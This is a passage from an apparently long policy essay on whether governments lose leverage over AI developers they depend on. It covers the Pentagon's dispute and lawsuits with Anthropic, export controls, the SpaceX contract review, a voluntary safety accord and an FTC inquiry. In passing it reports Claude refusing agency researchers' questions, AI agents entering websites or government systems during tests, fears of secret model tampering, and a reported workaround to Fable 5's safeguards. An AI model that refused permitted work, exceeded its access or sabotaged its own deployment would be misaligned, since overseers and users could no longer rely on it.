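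The Commerce Department then restricted the same technology. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5, a similar model with more safeguards, to the public. Three days later the department required Anthropic to keep both models from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic then disabled them for all its customers, including Americans. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made the models available again.

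The reason for the reversal is unclear. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service said the controls were aimed at keeping Mythos from the Chinese government, while others complained that the process that led to lifting them was opaque. Anthropic may have given something in return, or Commerce may have changed its mind, so the episode is poor evidence on whether threats work. It does show that such a measure can also hurt the government that imposes it, since the sudden loss of the two models reportedly led other countries to renew their efforts to rely less on American technology.

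### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic had sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each designation. In California, Lin blocked the section 3252 designation and both February orders on 26 March, and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had punished it without giving it a chance to respond, and had violated the statute.

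The Pentagon's case for the designation rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation if it felt the military had crossed one of its limits. He also complained that the company had grown hostile in the press and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. By the summer the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could access a model after it was installed. It argued instead that the company might secretly change a future model before delivering it.

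The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that Eric Hamilton, a lawyer for the government, had expressed the broader fear at an earlier hearing that Anthropic might go beyond raising concerns and "manipulate the software" so that it did not work as the military expected. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and that nobody had identified a reason to think Anthropic planned to do this.

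She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. If she is right, the government followed through despite its reliance on Claude partly because it expected to gain from the effect on other suppliers. The government also lost the case partly because of that motive. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI vendor, so it could have stopped buying Claude without breaking the law.

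The government argued in court that Anthropic might tamper with its models whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have averted the penalties. A target that expects punishment either way has little reason to comply. But Hegseth's threat had been explicitly conditional, and Michael was still offering a deal in March. The government's argument in court may reflect its legal strategy more than what it would have done if Anthropic had agreed.

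The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital technology in wartime. On 25 September it upheld the designation by a 2–1 vote, with the majority finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026; Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

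Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. It also held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the company's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was hostile. A supplier could presumably be a risk because of limits it had openly written into its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

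Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in their work for the department. It cannot enforce Hegseth's order that contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected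 the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Michael had reaffirmed the label in September, as the Milwaukee Sun reported in *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because it would not do what the Pentagon needed. This time he justified the label by the company's terms of service rather than the danger of sabotage. He said those terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two restrictions in the California court's record. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, Michael said it did not use it for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refused to allow, which leaves open the possibility of other uses.

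### What each side lost

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. A partner that had been paying the company millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation.

The larger figures come from Anthropic, which told the California court that the full restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It has since said that the blacklisting cost it billions in lost business. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* points out that this is the company's estimate and that no court has awarded it such a sum.

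Anthropic had reasons to describe the damage differently to different audiences. When the Pentagon designated it, the company insisted the designation would have little impact on its business, according to Semafor. In its litigation, it said the government was harming it irreparably. Its revenue kept growing, from an annual rate of $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. The day after Trump's order, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store.

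This growth doesn't disprove the company's claim, because it might have grown even faster without the dispute. Lin gave the figures little weight because she had already blocked many of the penalties by then. But investors were evidently not very frightened, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November by listing its shares on the Nasdaq.

The government's losses are harder to measure. The military had to replace a tool its staff liked, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. Trade associations told the court that contractors had to re-engineer their products to keep their Pentagon contracts. The total cost is unknown, and the Congressional Research Service lists the difficulty and expense of switching between AI models as a question Congress might examine.

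The Pentagon also didn't get what it had demanded. Almost nine months after the deadline, Michael was still complaining that Anthropic would not change its terms. The threat was credible, and the government carried it out, but it was ineffective. In the game, a threat is ineffective when the recipient would lose less from a cutoff than from complying. The Salvadoran army had no other patron ready to replace the United States, but Anthropic earned nearly all its revenue from other customers. After the California court blocked Hegseth's wider ban, the Pentagon could do much less to drive those customers away.

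## Whether governments lose leverage over AI developers they depend on

The Pentagon punished Anthropic while US forces were using Claude, so depending on a supplier doesn't always stop a government from carrying out a threat. But the Pentagon could turn to rival suppliers. A government may be more cautious when it cannot replace the company, or when it wants to enforce a safety rule against the whole industry.

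Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, differ from aid recipients in ways that affect all four premises of the argument about aid.

| | Wartime aid recipient | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| What the government can withhold | Money and weapons | Contracts, and sometimes permission to sell |
| What it loses by doing so | Some of the ally's chance of survival | The product, until a rival can replace it |
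| The other side's outside option | Often no other patron | Private customers |
| Other means of pressure | Few, because the recipient is sovereign | Taxes, fines, prosecution and compulsion |

The US government can take an American company to court, which it could not do with a Salvadoran colonel. It can also leave the decision to a judge or a consumer protection agency, neither of which needs Claude to fight a war. The premise that a government cannot bind itself in advance is therefore weaker for AI developers than it was for aid.

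### Rivalry with China

Early in Trump's second term, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued that governments are losing leverage. It said that talk of an AI arms race with China brings American companies government support and lets them portray calls for accountability as a danger to the nation. In its view, this helps make them "not just too big, but too strategically important, to fail".

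As evidence, the institute pointed out that opponents of regulation had cited the arms race to argue against a federal data protection law, a 2022 antitrust reform package and an AI accountability bill. It also reported that OpenAI had threatened to move its business elsewhere if the US government didn't support it enough. This threat resembles that of the Cold War client that mentioned an interest in the other superpower's ideology.

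The companies' use of this argument doesn't prove that it persuaded anyone, since bills fail in Congress for many reasons. Trump does seem to accept it. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reported that he opposed AI regulations because they would put the United States at a disadvantage against China. If he means it, the US stake in competing with China discourages the government from making threats at all, as its stake in Vietnam may have done when Washington asked so little of Diem.

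But rivalry with China can also lead a government to restrict its own companies. The AI Now Institute said the arms race has hurt American firms as well as helped them, because limits on chip exports closed off a huge market for Nvidia and others.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats a government's dependence on AI developers as a reason for more state control. If AI models become central to cyber operations, targeting or logistics, it argues, the government will demand guaranteed access and the right to override the company. The developers would stay in private hands but would have to report to the government, let it test their models and give it priority in a crisis. They would struggle to refuse because they need the government's help with chips, electricity, permits and foreign markets.

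Both arguments could be right, because they concern different things a government might want. A government that badly needs a model has a strong reason to secure access to it but only a weak reason to delay its release over a safety problem. The Cairo Review adds that each intervention makes freely available models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who worry that Washington might cut them off.

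### The review of SpaceX's contracts

A dispute with Elon Musk in June 2025 showed how much the US government depended on SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company. After Musk criticised President Trump's tax and spending bill, Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's businesses. Musk replied that SpaceX would "begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately" (quoted by Elizabeth Warren's Senate office in *Amid Trump-Musk Fight, Warren Presses Rubio on National Security Contingency Plans*, 2025). He withdrew the threat within hours. In a letter asking for the government's contingency plans, Warren noted that Dragon was the only American vessel that could carry astronauts to and from the International Space Station.

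The White House then ordered the Defense Department and NASA to gather details of SpaceX's contracts so it would be ready to retaliate, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online. The company's federal contracts were worth about $22 billion. On 9 June an official at the General Services Administration, which oversees much federal purchasing, asked agencies for "scorecards" listing the value of each contract and whether a competitor could do the work. White House and Pentagon officials concluded that most of the contracts were critical to defence or NASA, though they kept some under scrutiny, according to Investing.com's *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025).

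Several outlets reported that conclusion, but there is little independent evidence for it. Investing.com, Political Wire's *Trump Aides Found Most SpaceX Contracts Were Vital* (2025) and Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) all relied on one Wall Street Journal article, which cited unnamed people. Reuters's own reporting confirms that the review took place but not how it ended.

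If the Journal was right, officials looked for contracts to cut and stopped because they had no good substitute for SpaceX. This is close to what the central claim predicts. But Trump had made no clear demand that Musk could accept or refuse, and SpaceX hadn't broken a rule. Dependence protected the company from a president's anger, but we can't infer from this whether it would also have protected it from a safety regulator.

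The press reports probably also strengthened SpaceX's position, because the company could now read that officials thought they couldn't do without it. A government can reduce this kind of dependence, but only slowly. Bloomberg Government's *NASA Opening Up SpaceX Moon Landing Contract to Competition* (2025) reports that in October 2025 NASA's acting administrator said he was opening SpaceX's contract to land astronauts on the moon to other companies. He did this because of delays with SpaceX's Starship spacecraft, not because of the quarrel.

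SpaceX became an AI developer after the review, when it acquired xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, in February 2026. The Pentagon could replace Grok much more easily than it could replace SpaceX's rockets, but a government that wants to punish the AI business now has to consider how the owner of the rockets might retaliate.

### Fines and rival developers

Withholding business is only one way a government can put pressure on a company, and it often hurts the government more than many of the others. In the game of aid and refusal, the threat of a full cutoff was credible only up to a stake of 50. If a government instead threatens to fine a developer 10, and the fine would add only 0.001 to the chance of losing the developer's services, the threat is credible up to a stake of 10,000.

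A fine small enough to do the government little harm may also do the company little harm. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so a fine of $100 million would be about 0.6 per cent of that. Like the senators' vote to withhold $33 million from Pakistan, the threat of such a fine would be easy to believe and easy to ignore. A fine large enough to change a company's plans might also slow work the government depends on, which would make the threat harder to believe.

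Governments can also compel developers to cooperate. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models share their safety test results, as the Cairo Review recounts. Such an order gets the government information without depriving it of the product. Other companies can also give officials information about a developer. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon, whose data centres host AI models, alerted the government to a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before the June export controls.

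Rival developers reduce the government's stake in any one of them. Suppose four developers' models are worth 10, 9, 8 and 7 to a government that needs only one. If the best developer withdrew, the government would lose only 1, because it could switch to the second best, but it would lose 10 if all four withdrew. The AI Now Institute's argument about China concerns the larger loss, while a dispute with a single company usually risks only the smaller one.

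This protects the government only while the other developers behave differently from the one it is punishing. If all four break the same safety rule and the penalty is exclusion, a government that enforces the rule consistently loses the full 10. It could still punish one company as an example and hope the rest comply, but a developer that sees its rivals breaking the rule too has good reason to think it won't be punished.

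One AI developer may also depend on another for computing power. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceX under terms running into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If the government shut down SpaceX's data centres over a problem with Grok, it could disrupt Claude too.

### When the government is the customer

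Anthropic may have refused in February 2026 because Amodei didn't believe Hegseth's threat (in the game's terms, q was too low). Or he may have believed it but thought that dropping the two limits on Claude's use would be worse than the punishment (L was below c).

Later events favour the second explanation. Anthropic could hardly doubt the threat after the government had carried it out, yet it hadn't changed its terms by late November. This isn't conclusive, because by then Anthropic had already suffered part of the loss and could hope the courts would undo the rest. But Amodei's earlier offer to help the Pentagon switch suppliers also favours this explanation.

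The contract was easy to give up because it made up so little of Anthropic's revenue. Asianet Newsable reported in *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* that more than 1,900 customers had each paid the company at least $1 million over the past year.

Losing those customers would have been far worse. Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that the government's attitude could damage its relations with customers, though companies routinely include such warnings, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, by thezvi's count, so it could survive a bad year or two.

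A supplier can also make threats. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, pointed out that the only way OpenAI could force the Pentagon to respect the limits in its contract was to end it. OpenAI said it could do so if the government broke the terms, but didn't expect that to happen.

This puts OpenAI in the donor's position. Its threat to leave is credible if it would lose little by leaving, and effective if the Pentagon needs its models. A company with large private revenue would lose little. Whether the Pentagon needs OpenAI's models depends on the same rivals that protect the Pentagon's own leverage, since a customer with several suppliers can do without one.

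Punishing Anthropic made such threats riskier for every supplier. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The court also noted that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. A supplier that warns the Pentagon it will enforce its contract may therefore give the Pentagon grounds to exclude it.

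Duffy also quotes a senior defence official who, before the deadline, complained that disentangling Anthropic's tools would be painful and promised to "make sure they pay a price" for it. In the game, the pain of leaving is a reason not to carry out the threat, but this official treated it as a reason to punish the company. Anger at being dependent can make a threat believable even when carrying it out would hurt the one who made it, though anger may not have determined Hegseth's decision.

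In the quarrel with SpaceX, both sides had a lot to lose, and both mostly backed down. In the dispute with Anthropic, both sides had less to lose, at least from ending the contract, and neither gave way. Two quarrels involving very different personalities don't establish a rule, but they fit the idea that the outcome depends on how easily each side can replace the other.

### Safety rules and demands for military access

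When the Pentagon demands access to a model, it is asking the company to supply more. Enforcing a safety rule can instead leave the government without a model it wanted, because the rule may require the company to delay a release or spend money on testing. The two demands also affect rivals differently. OpenAI gained business when Anthropic refused the Pentagon, but a safety rule that covers every developer gives them all a reason to want it weakened.

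AI companies had spent several years asking Washington for rules, according to Harvey's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reported that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, suspects some of them want rules that would keep out competitors. If the companies are asking for regulation and the government refuses, the lack of a rule is poor evidence that the companies have too much leverage.

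The two demands can also conflict. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials asked the appeals court in October 2026 to reconsider its ruling against Anthropic. They argued that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. After punishing a company for its safeguards in February, a government will find it harder to insist on safeguards in September.

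On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page in which they promised to have:

- internal controls to monitor models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons,
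- an internal team to check that the controls work,
- an independent outside auditor, and
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and the auditor.

The Accord is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time".

Officials have since added deadlines. They met the companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January too. Narrow, checkable demands like these worked best in El Salvador, but the White House announced no penalty for missing the deadlines.

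An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may also be too lenient. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed to a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who can do them.

The government never threatened to enforce anything tougher than the Accord, so we cannot tell from the Accord whether it could have. Officials may have settled for promises because they feared slowing the industry, or because they dislike regulation in general. The Accord's one clear effect on leverage comes from the companies' agreement to meet regularly and set standards. These meetings could spread good practice, but they also let the developers agree on how much they will accept. If they all take the same position, the government loses much of the advantage of having rivals to choose from. Crowell & Moring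 notes that private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow down AI development.

### The FTC inquiry

The FTC has the power to enforce the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. On 30 September it made public an inquiry into AI companies, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The inquiry followed a series of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, entered websites or government systems during tests. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that both companies had used to analyse such incidents.

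On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) first reported this in *Scoop*. The agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the FTC wouldn't confirm whether OpenAI's executives were among them. By 4 November the agency had not announced legal action against either company or a date for the testimony.

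The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI even though the Pentagon had recently turned to it as a replacement for Anthropic. OpenAI is the more useful test of whether governments lose leverage over developers they depend on, because an investigation of Anthropic alone might have looked like a continuation of its existing conflict with the administration.

But the government gives up almost nothing by asking for documents. It would face a harder decision if the FTC found a violation and wanted to stop OpenAI from offering a model that the armed forces were using. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

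Ferguson's other job may influence that decision. He helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is another of its leaders. The Force is supposed to keep the United States ahead in AI, and it is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Enforcement by an agency with no stake in the product is usually credible, but less so if the agency's chairman is also responsible for keeping the country ahead in AI.

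### If the government owned shares

Government ownership would create a new stake. On 5 June 2026 Trump said that the government might take shares in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Harvey, citing Semafor, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are savings accounts for children. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a government investment fund. They had not decided by mid-June. In July, Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company.

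Anthropic did not take part in the June proposal. In October it announced that it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, if shareholders approved. The company would own the fund, so the government would not gain a stake in Anthropic's profits.

A 5 per cent holding in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion. If a safety rule reduced the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $5 billion on paper by enforcing it. In the game, that loss comes on top of pS and makes the threat less credible.

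The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows how large such swings can be. The government bought 9.9 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion in August 2025. The holding rose to $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion as Intel's shares dropped, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. But the officials who enforce a rule don't lose their own money when the shares fall, so the swings could affect their decisions less than one would expect from the amounts involved.

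A government's willingness to punish an AI developer depends largely on which developers it holds shares in. If it held 5 per cent of every developer and punished one, customers might simply move to another, and the gains and losses on its shares would roughly cancel out. If it held shares in only one, it would have a reason to go easy on that company and be hard on the rest. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar objection in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, comparing the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Even with shares in every developer, the government would lose money from a rule that lowered the value of the whole industry.

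If the shares also came with voting rights or a veto over major decisions, the government could use its position as a shareholder to block a dangerous release. Ownership could therefore weaken or strengthen its leverage, depending on these terms and the size of the holding.

The idea has since spread to companies that supply AI developers. CBS News reported in December that Trump was considering a stake in Nvidia, which makes the chips most developers rely on. He had said on 23 November that he would have "loved" one but was concerned about legal problems such as insider trading. A stake in Nvidia could make the government reluctant to slow any developer, because they all buy chips.

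### What would show that dependence had stopped enforcement

Showing that dependence stopped a government from enforcing a rule requires a rule that binds the company, a known violation and an official with the power to act on it. The Accord's deadlines are only promises, so a government that does nothing when a developer misses them has not failed to enforce a binding rule. Even when all three conditions are met, inaction could have other causes, such as weak evidence, a small staff or a belief that the rule was a bad one.

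The most direct proof that a government had lost leverage over an AI developer would be a record of officials deciding not to act because they needed the company. The SpaceX scorecards are the closest example so far. A similar document from the Pentagon, advising a regulator to leave a developer alone until a replacement was ready, would be strong evidence. So would a formal national security exemption, like the waivers for Pakistan.

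Without such records, researchers could compare how the government treats similar violations by different developers. If it punished developers it could easily replace and spared those it couldn't, the pattern would resemble what Carter and Stone found in votes at the United Nations. Researchers could also look at when the government acts. If a regulator ignored a violation for a year and acted soon after the armed forces switched to another model, it would look as if it had been waiting for the switch.

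State governments offer another comparison, because they don't depend on these companies to fight wars. On 14 October, the same day that the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI, arguing that ChatGPT harms minors. If states regularly go to court while federal agencies with similar evidence and powers do not, dependence becomes a more likely explanation for the federal inaction. One lawsuit is too little evidence of that pattern, particularly as the FTC is asking about different harms.

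People outside the government can't tell whether officials let a developer off unless they know what it had to do. In August the administration was keeping its framework for the most advanced models private, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for the framework's release, arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews of AI models.

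A penalty that deprived the government of a model it was using and could not replace would be evidence against the claim. The June 2026 export controls on Mythos 5 came fairly close, but they lasted only 18 days, and the Commerce Department may have lifted them because the government wanted the model back.
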